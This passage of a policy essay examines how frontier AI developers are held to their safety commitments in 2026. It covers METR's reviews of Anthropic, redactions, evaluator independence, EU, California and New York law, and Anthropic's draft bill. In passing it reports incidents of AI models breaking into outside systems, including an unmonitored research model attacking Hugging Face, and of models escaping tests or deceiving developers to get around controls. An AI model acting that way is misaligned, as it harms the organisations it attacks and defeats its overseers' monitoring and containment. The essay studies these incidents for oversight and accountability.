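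An embedded evaluator may also be able to choose which records to inspect, which matters more than how many are inspected. Suppose a company promises to monitor every run in which an AI agent uses tools. An evaluator draws 300 runs at random from the complete list and finds that all of them were monitored. By the 3/n rule for failed attempts, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of runs go unmonitored. If the company picks the 300 runs, the evaluator learns nothing about the rest. The list also has to be complete. Nobody at OpenAI was monitoring the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, and a company that overlooks a run when it sets up monitoring may overlook it again when it lists runs for evaluators.

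### METR's review of the misalignment claim

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

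METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

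METR's agreement may therefore not last long. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but this reason for thinking a model safe weakens as models become more capable. Unless the safeguards and the evidence about models' aims improve at the same time, the same argument would support a less reassuring conclusion about the next model.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Readers can therefore follow METR's whole argument, although they cannot see the examples about monitoring. The reviewers had only the company's written case to work from, so they could find weak steps in the reasoning but would have struggled to notice a fact that Anthropic had left out.

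### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR had much more information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. They relied on Anthropic's records for those models.

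Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) opens with the broader statement that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR is uncertain how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to other work.

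Much of the evidence that METR could publish comes from an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic maintains its own version. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

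METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Anthropic's models are also saturating more and more of its benchmarks.

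METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling, which this example would meet only if gains from other sources count.

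Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in their own work. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, but the two figures are compatible. If AI made people 12 times faster at 55 percent of what it takes to build a better model, and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more. But an experiment that takes minutes to write may still have to wait days for a training run.

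### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

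Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

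Readers can follow METR's reasoning from the benchmark scores to the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and they can compare the released models with those of other companies. But that range is too wide to show whether the pace had doubled. To accept "about twice", and especially the 80 percent attributed to AI, readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence it could not show them. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

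### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this, as did other news outlets. METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

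The public sentence was literally true of Anthropic's central estimate, and nobody has shown that the company meant to mislead. But Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, and a reader who saw only "not yet" could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. That reader would not have guessed that Anthropic thought it might already have passed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the July models had passed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

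Only someone with both the public and internal versions of a company's report could discover that the public summary is more comforting than the company's own analysis. METR had received redacted and unredacted drafts since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and in March 2026 it worked from an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Comparing the drafts takes little time, requires no new tests, and catches a problem that no technical test would find.

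Outside reviewers can also correct errors in a company's documents. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that its February argument had overlooked that a large speed-up could come before full automation. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response. By August, that kind of speed-up had become the main issue.

### What the evaluator depends on

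METR could do its November work only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR reported this, so the public at least knows that the check did not take place.

Both reviews also came late. They looked back at models of 15 July but appeared 97 and 113 days later, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime. If progress was twice as fast as before, those 113 days brought as much change as seven and a half months used to. A review this late can't prevent a release, though it can correct the record and influence the next decision.

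METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. It has also received access to and free use of models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Evaluators' career prospects are harder to separate from their work. One member of the November team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Other evaluators will probably face the same situation, because companies want to hire people who can assess frontier models.

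Limits on what outside evaluators can publish have loosened. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced new terms and "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the terms quoted in Syzov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. For the November assessment, which began in August, Anthropic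 kept the much broader right to redact any non-public information.

The new terms would be a clear improvement if Anthropic reads the categories narrowly. But METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and no contract can entirely remove that pressure.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges objects that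 those supervisors have the power of the state behind them, while METR is there only at Anthropic's invitation.

The objection about authority is correct, because METR can publish a finding but cannot order Anthropic to act on it. The objection about independence fits less well with what METR published in the two months after Gyges wrote. METR called one of Anthropic's central arguments far from adequate, reported that the company had understated its speed-up, and disclosed the dropped check. An evaluator afraid of losing access would have had good reason to leave these out. However, METR's record can't show whether it avoided other subjects, and a team of six can examine only a small part of what thousands of people do.

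More evaluators would make the public less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Evaluators can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. An outside assessment therefore doesn't have to conceal most of its evidence, although a company's rate of progress is probably a more valuable trade secret than the behaviour of its agents.

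### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who have to judge how freely they may talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

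The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes briefing an outside evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or how, and a company with trade secrets needs such rules. But a broadly worded rule also lets a company punish unwelcome candour as carelessness. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies to judge between the two accounts. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, other employees now have reason to check with a manager before answering an evaluator's question, and the evaluator may then hear only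 what the manager approves. A written list of what staff may tell a named evaluator without asking permission would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

Employees who think their company has broken a commitment can also report it internally. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to include an anonymous channel for reporting breaches. California now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous channel for staff who work on serious risks. These channels are useful for breaches that executives don't know about, but much less useful when the executives made the decision, unless the report reaches the board or someone outside the company.

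### Government testers

Governments can give testers resources that a nonprofit cannot, such as classified knowledge of how weapons work. In the United States, this task falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which grew out of the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI reached testing agreements with AI developers in May 2026. The White House followed in August with a vetting procedure that it did not publish.

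These tests belong at the levels of early access and access without safeguards. They can show what a model can do before its public release, and a government can keep a dangerous result secret while the developer fixes the problem. The tests do not show whether the company monitors its own agents or has told the public the truth about its progress, unless the testers also examine internal records.

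If officials don't publish which models a testing procedure covers or what result counts as a failure, customers learn very little from a company's statement that its model passed. Outsiders also can't see whether officials treated two companies alike, or approved a model because it was commercially or militarily useful. Officials could publish the criteria and the list of tested models while keeping the dangerous test questions secret. The British AI Security Institute has reported unwelcome findings about named models, including the attacks by Mythos 5, without publishing instructions that an attacker could use.

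### How companies have kept earlier promises

Bengio and colleagues cite *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. The study scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scheme based on the eight commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was only slightly above half. For securing model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

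A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. An auditor could check the protection itself without revealing how it works.

Outsiders should find it easier to check whether a company has published a report, but even this can lead to a dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes its tests of a model. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release had been "experimental" and that it had already tested the model for safety. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google maintained that it was keeping them.

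The dispute is about whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release. The facts are mostly public, so better access would not have settled it. Google could reasonably want feedback before writing a final report. But the risk to the public depends on who can use a model, whatever the company calls it, so the critics' reading fits the purpose of the commitment better. Google could have avoided the argument by publishing the results it already had.

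### Which secrets an auditor could keep

Anthropic says it withholds information about its safety work mainly because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its redaction categories also include customer privacy and legal privilege. OpenAI withheld the names of the programs that Astra had broken into.

An independent auditor who promises confidentiality can address most of these concerns by inspecting an unpatched flaw, a customer's conversation or a training method and publishing only a conclusion about it. Legal privilege is harder to protect this way, because a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider may lose the right to keep it out of court. But an auditor seldom needs to see that advice to find out what a model did or whether a filter was running.

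If Anthropic published the methods behind its speed-up, other developers could copy them, which would accelerate the race Anthropic says it wants to slow. This is a good reason to keep the methods from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep them from a second evaluator, bound by the same rules as METR, who could check whether METR had read the redacted evidence correctly. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. A company could also publish sensitive figures after a delay, once rivals have little left to learn from them.

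Outsiders can check some claims without revealing a company's secrets. An embedded evaluator could look at the records of Anthropic's computing clusters and publish a yes or no on whether it has delayed pretraining. Competitors would learn nothing they could use, because Amodei has already announced the delay. Anthropic dropped a check of how it divides its computing power between capability and safety, but that check is nearly as simple. If the exact share for safety is too sensitive to publish, an evaluator could confirm whether it is above a stated minimum.

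## What happens when a limit has the force of law

METR can report that a company has fallen short of its own policy, but it cannot fine the company or hold back a model. A government can do both if the law gives it the power. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law for developers of frontier models, and the three laws differ in their requirements and the size of their penalties.

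### Three legal duties

A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. It can require the developer to assess and reduce the risks from its models, regardless of what the developer promised in its framework. Or it can set a red line that developers must not cross.

Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and its filters miss half of the dangerous requests. If the law only requires the company to follow its own framework, officials have to find out whether the framework promised better filters. If the law requires the company to reduce risk, they have to judge whether the filters are good enough. If the law sets a red line, they only have to show that the model has crossed it.

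California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), mainly requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that companies would have to be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". New York's RAISE Act now follows a similar model. The state's legislature first passed a stricter text that banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

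The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to test those models, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories also promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risk acceptable. This comes close to a duty to stop, but each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

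None of the three laws bans models from having a specific ability. The AI Act does ban certain uses, such as social scoring, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, so legislators are willing to set red lines. But it is much easier for an inspector to check whether an authority is scoring its citizens than whether a model could double a novice's chance of making a weapon.

| | Main duty | Who enforces it | Since when | Maximum penalty |
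|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risk | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
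| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | State attorney general | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### When a company can rewrite its own rule

A duty to follow a framework is only as strict as the framework, which the company can change. For example, a developer's framework might require filters that block 95 percent of dangerous requests, while its new model's filters block 90 percent. Releasing the model would violate SB 53, but the developer could comply by first lowering the figure in its framework to 90 percent, which would leave the danger to the public unchanged.

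California limits such changes. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons for the change. The framework must cover certain topics, including thresholds, safeguards and internal use, so a company cannot delete any of them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so inventing a technical reason for the change could violate the law.

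No official has to approve a company's changes to its rules, and the company could release a model under a weaker rule before the public has seen the change. The main deterrent is having to defend the change publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause anyway, although it did so in its voluntary policy and not in its legal compliance documents. If a rule is loosely worded, a company may be able to dispute what it means instead of rewriting it, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

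There are good reasons to let companies revise their rules. Tests stop being useful once models score near the maximum, and if companies could never loosen a rule, their lawyers would make sure the first version promised very little. The penalty for breaking a rule already gives them some reason to promise little.

A company can less easily weaken its duty under the AI Act by rewriting its framework, because the duty comes from the Act itself. Under the code, a signatory may revise its framework if it records what it changed and why, and it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Commission can still argue that the weaker framework fails to meet the Act. However, neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so the Commission would have to show that the company's safeguards were inadequate. In California, the attorney general only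 has to compare what a company did with what it wrote.

### The first European cases

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in the autumn of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests went to the providers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The AI Office also asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

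The requests followed the Hugging Face incident and the tests in which Claude models got into three other organisations' systems. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

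The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them. Bloomberg's sources described a different view, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The wording of the Act supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models ended up in those conditions, though neither company intended it. The Act also requires developers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development, a requirement that would have little effect if nothing before release counted. But this duty falls on providers of models on the market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. The exemption would be harder to claim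 for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

The timing could also complicate a fine. The attack on Hugging Face peaked in mid-July, about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The duties already applied at the time, but OpenAI could argue that it should not be fined for conduct that predates the Commission's power to fine.

The exemption has a sensible purpose, since companies might run fewer tests if they could be fined for the dangerous behaviour those tests reveal. But the question in these cases is whether the companies contained their tests properly, and a regulator could penalise poor containment without punishing anyone for discovering what a model can do. If the exemption covers all internal testing, the Commission could not act on a company's most capable models until they were released, and some may never be.

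California's law has a similar gap. It requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Developers might not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody unless it involved such deception.

### What a fine is worth

As in the game between two companies, the chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Take a company with a turnover of €30 billion, or about €82 million a day. The maximum European fine is

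0.03 × €30 billion = €900 million,

which is 11 days' revenue. If the company thinks it has a 20 percent chance of being fined, the expected cost is €180 million, or about two days' revenue.

Suppose complying means delaying a new model that would raise revenue by 10 percent, or €8.2 million a day. The expected fine equals 22 days of that extra revenue, so a company that cared only about money would accept a delay of up to 22 days. If the maximum fine were certain, it would accept a delay of up to 110 days.

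These figures assume the maximum fine, and regulators often impose less. The Act also bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, so a company whose revenue has tripled since then would pay at most 1 percent of its current revenue. However, serving a model is expensive, so the company's profit from each extra day of sales would be less than €8.2 million, and a fine would weigh more heavily than the comparison suggests.

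The American penalties are far smaller. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, about 18 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year. New York's is $3 million, which is less than an hour of that company's revenue. A court might count many violations, but even a hundred at the California maximum would total little more than a day's revenue.

A small fine can still matter because it comes with an official finding that the company broke the law. If news of a violation lowered the value of a trillion-dollar company by a tenth of a percent, its shareholders would lose $1 billion. Customers might also ask questions, and an official finding would be harder to dismiss than a watchdog group's accusation. Fines could also get larger. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes fines tied to global revenue that increase with each repeated violation. If they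 started at 3 percent and doubled each time, a third violation would cost 12 percent of annual revenue, or about 44 days' worth.

### Taking a model off the market

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, which is a stronger power than the fine. Suppose the company in the example makes a fifth of its revenue in the EU, or €16.4 million a day. An order stopping all these sales would cost it as much as the maximum fine after 55 days. The losses would keep growing until the company fixed the problem, so it couldn't treat the order as a business expense, as it can a fine.

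In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because an order would normally cover one model and customers could switch to the company's older ones. The order would also have a limited effect on some of the dangers. It could stop European customers from misusing the model, but the company could keep training it, using it internally and selling it elsewhere. For example, an agent that escaped from a test in California could still attack a hospital in Lyon.

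Using the power would also hurt Europe. Businesses that had built products on the model would lose it, and the American government might retaliate. A company that expects these consequences to deter the Commission will not take the threat very seriously. A power limited to new releases might be more credible, because nobody depends on a model that has not been released.

### The White House accord

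The American government has so far preferred promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.
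- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord creates no legal duties and contains no penalties, though it states that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. A bill on the review of AI models failed to advance in the Senate the same day.

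Supporters see the speed of the agreement as an advantage. In a single day, six competing companies accepted outside audits and board oversight, which Congress had not required in three years of debate. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

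The four layers would help with some of the failures of 2026. An internal team checking OpenAI's monitoring might have noticed that nobody was watching the model that broke into Hugging Face. But the accord contains no capability threshold, so an auditor can report that a company's controls work even if nobody has decided what the company should do about a dangerous model. The accord also depends on executives passing bad news upwards. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

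Other laws can give a voluntary promise some legal force. American regulators can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face either action. But these laws punish false statements, so they would not apply to a company that openly dropped the accord.

### Anthropic's draft bill

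In its 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should be able to block dangerous models. The company began circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. The reaction was hostile, and much of the criticism came from people who had long wanted such a law.

The draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the European law, and sets its strictest rules for large companies. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Rijo describe it, the government would need several steps to stop a model:

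1. An outside evaluator, registered with the Department of Commerce, examines the developer's models every 180 days. The developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to report it to the department.
3. The department decides whether to petition a federal court in Washington and makes its own case there.
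4. The court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Under the draft described in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the risk has to be foreseeable and imminent. It has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The draft left the amounts of its penalties blank.

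Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion as taken directly from California law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American research organisation CSIS, found that current US bills all define catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. But California uses its figures to determine which risks a company has to plan for and write about, whereas the draft uses them to determine when the government may act. Setting the figures high in a disclosure law reduces the number of dangers companies write about, but in a law that blocks models it forces the government to let some dangerous ones through.

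The requirement that a risk be imminent may matter more than either figure. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and there is no sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. Officials could argue that a model capable of it might do far worse next time, but they would struggle to show when. Most evidence about dangerous abilities has the same limitation. A test can show that a model is able to attack a power grid, but not that someone is about to use it to do so.

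### The case against the draft

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This seems likely unless someone sets a minimum standard, since the developer chooses and pays the evaluators. Anthropic's draft would never let the Department of Commerce set that standard.

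The instructions to the court also favour the developer. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft includes no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop any other agency, state legislature or state court from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim therefore argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He does consider it better than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

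Federal law would also replace state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, including the main parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, while leaving laws on child safety and civil rights in place. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same. Companies have a reasonable interest in a single set of rules, and Cimino cites the federal rules for nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents for replacing state rules. But those federal rules require companies to prove safety first. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence before it can operate, and most high-risk devices need federal approval before anyone can sell them. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to prove danger.

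Who bears the burden of proof matters most when a test is saturated and its result is therefore inconclusive. A developer that has to prove its model is safe can't release it on that result, but can if the government has to prove the model is dangerous.

### Whether to block first or hear the case first

Cimino mainly argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs legal safeguards against abuse. He wants a court to act quickly in an emergency but still apply a meaningful standard, and he agrees that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". The worry about abuse is plausible. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, describes Anthropic as a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted.

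Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes could be permanent. He says the government has already done this once, with Anthropic's Fable 5, but in such an improvised way that it damaged relations with American allies. He would prefer a formal procedure that lets the company quickly challenge a takedown in court.

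An invented example shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a court needs 14 days to hear a case, and taking the model down for that time costs $20 million a day, or $280 million in all. If the model really is dangerous, suppose it has a 0.1 percent chance each day of causing $200 billion in damage. The chance that this happens during the hearing is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.4 percent, so leaving the model in use costs $2.8 billion on average. Blocking first is better if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

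$280 million / $2.8 billion, or about 10 percent.

Officials required to prove that a catastrophe is imminent would need to be far more than 10 percent certain. The 10 percent figure would be even lower for a worse or irreversible catastrophe. But the calculation assumes that officials act in good faith. If some of their orders would be political, each use of the power might also punish a company for its opinions, and a fast court hearing afterwards would limit that damage but not prevent it. Mowshowitz's procedure seems the better compromise, provided that the hearing takes place within days.

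### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic promised to rewrite the parts of the draft that override state law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for legislation that go considerably further. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. Embedded evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another rule would moderate how fast abilities advance across the industry.

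| | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| What the government could block | A model's release or use | Commercial release, and internal training and use |
| When it could act | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
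| Who decides | A federal court, if the Department of Commerce petitions it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Replaces those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

The principles address several objections to the draft. Licensing would make it harder for evaluators to compete by being lenient. Authority over internal training and use would cover models that a company never sells, which European law may not. Lotz quotes Amodei as wanting any federal bill to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" for safety rules.

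They are also much vaguer. A court could apply the figure of $1 billion, even if it was badly chosen, but an official who liked or disliked the company could interpret "unacceptable risk" to mean almost anything. Amodei wants a well-defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but officials following that process would still need a definition of the risk. The speed limit would also need a definition, since it would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and the companies already disagree about how to measure these. A law would have to settle most of the wording questions that the safety frameworks have left open.

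Amodei's strongest reason for a law is that voluntary limits fail if a single company ignores them. Stanton quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Critics can answer that Anthropic proposed less in the only bill text it is known to have circulated than it did in an essay. Cimino explains that some of the newer ideas were not ready for legislative language. That may be true of the speed limit, but licensed evaluators were already in the FRONTIER Act.

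Whether any of this becomes law will depend on the new Congress, in which Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so a federal blocking power would need many Republican votes. Winning those votes may require limits on state AI laws, because Cimino noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not also restrict the states. A weak federal law that also restricts the states could leave developers with fewer binding duties than they have now.

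## Whether limits can hold across rival developers and states

A federal law could stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model, but it would not apply to Moonshot AI in Beijing, which put the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro online in November 2026. When one company or country keeps a limit and its rivals do not, the limit may only delay when anyone can use the restricted ability.

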